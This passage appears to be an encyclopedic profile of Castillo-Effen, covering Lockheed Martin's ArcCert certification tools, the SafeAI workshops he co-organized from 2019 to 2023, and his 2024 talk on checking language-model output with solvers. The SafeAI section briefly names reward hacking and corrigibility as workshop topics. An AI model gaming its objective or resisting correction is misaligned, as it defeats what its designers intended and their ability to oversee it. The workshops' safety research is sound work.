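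Lockheed Martin has since tried related technology on its own software. Castillo-Effen and Traub describe ArcCert, a set of tools that builds digital assurance cases as developers write the software. Traub is a certification specialist who has approved software on behalf of the US Federal Aviation Administration for 25 years. Pilot projects used ArcCert to prepare for certification against DO-178, a standard for aviation software, and MIL-HDBK-516, a military airworthiness handbook. Users reported spending less time and effort on preparation, but the published summary gives no figures, and both presenters work for the company that built the tools. The summary mentions AI as a possible aid to certification but does not describe certifying a learned component.

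### The SafeAI workshops

Through SafeAI, Castillo-Effen worked with people who approached AI safety in different ways. SafeAI's *The AAAI's Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety* lists its subjects as safety engineering, ethically aligned design, regulation and standards. The SafeAI call for 2021 invited papers on certification and runtime monitoring, as well as reward hacking (an AI system scoring well on its objective without doing what its designers wanted), corrigibility (whether people can correct or shut down a system), and the safety of artificial general intelligence.

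He helped organize each of the five SafeAI workshops or edit its proceedings. Three publications cover the years between the first workshop and the last: *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI 2020)*, *The AAAI-21 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI 2021)* by Espinoza, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2021), and *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2022 (SafeAI 2022)*.

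| Date | Place | Castillo-Effen's fellow organizers or editors |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January 2019 | Honolulu | Huáscar Espinoza, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Xiaowei Huang, José Hernández-Orallo |
| 7 February 2020 | New York | Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Huang, Hernández-Orallo, Xin Cynthia Chen, Richard Mallah, John McDermid |
| 8 February 2021 | Online | Same as 2020 |
| February 2022 | Online | Same as 2020, plus Gabriel Pedroza |
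| 13–14 February 2023 | Washington, DC | Pedroza, Huang, Chen, Andreas Theodorou, Hernández-Orallo, Mallah, McDermid |

There is no sign of a sixth edition. In January 2026 the workshop's website still showed the call for 2023.

Espinoza and Pedroza came from CEA LIST, a French public institute for applied technology, and McDermid, a specialist in safety-critical systems, came from the University of York. Other organizers had ties to research on long-term risk. Mallah was at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale dangers from technology, and Ó hÉigeartaigh was at Cambridge, home of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). CSER's *SafeAI Workshop* (2019) describes the centre as a co-organizer. Huang was a computer scientist at Liverpool, and Hernández-Orallo was one at the Universitat Politècnica de València.

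The SafeAI programmes covered both artificial general intelligence and practical engineering. In 2019, Peter Eckersley gave an invited talk on why an artificial general intelligence should not have a utility function, and the first session was about planning and operating autonomous systems. In 2023, as Pedroza and colleagues record, Stuart Russell, Song-Chun Zhu and Mark Nitzberg discussed artificial general intelligence and alignment, while Martin Rothfelder of Siemens spoke about driverless regional trains. One session that year included papers on assurance cases for machine learning in autonomous systems and medical devices.

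The organizers wanted these groups to argue with one another. Presenters had ten minutes each, and a discussant then critically reviewed the session's papers before a general debate. The organizers' 2021 call told presenters not to worry about the short time, since a workshop talk could at best advertise the paper, and a longer one might lose people from other disciplines. Castillo-Effen chaired the 2020 session on adversarial machine learning, which covered inputs designed to fool AI systems. The programmes show that engineers and alignment researchers took part in the same workshops, but they are poor evidence of whether either group changed its methods as a result.

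The workshop accepted 13 of 44 submissions as full papers in 2021 and 17 of 48 in 2023. It accepted another 11 as posters in each of those years.

### Castillo-Effen's own statements on AI

The prefaces to the 2021 and 2023 workshops call for bridging short-term and long-term perspectives on AI safety. Eight people signed each preface, and nothing shows which passages Castillo-Effen wrote or whether he had a particular view of long-term risk. In *Leading Innovations in AI and Machine Learning*, Lockheed Martin describes a long-standing commitment to ethical technology and an advisory committee on AI ethics.

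Castillo-Effen's talks from 2023 and 2024 are better evidence of what he thinks, because each carries a notice that the views are his alone. They are about justified confidence in particular systems and do not discuss artificial general intelligence or catastrophic risk.

He was most direct about generative AI in a May 2024 talk, *AI-enabled Rapid Intelligent Systems Engineering*. He considered language models promising in the early stages of design, where they could suggest requirements, propose alternatives or play devil's advocate. He also called their user interface "broken", because their answers do not sound less confident when they are less reliable, as a person's would.

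His remedy was to connect the model to a tool that can check its work. One slide shows a model adding 17,489 and 12,384 and getting 29,871. In a second arrangement, the model passes the problem to a solver, which returns the correct answer, 29,873. Language models have become much better at arithmetic since then, but the same arrangement applies to harder engineering problems. One planned experiment involved a military drone carrying up to 35 pounds over as much as 13 miles of enemy territory. A language model would draft the requirements from a description of the mission, and an aircraft performance simulator would check whether they were feasible. Castillo-Effen accepted generative AI even in high-criticality work, provided engineers could guarantee its accuracy or independently corroborate its output.
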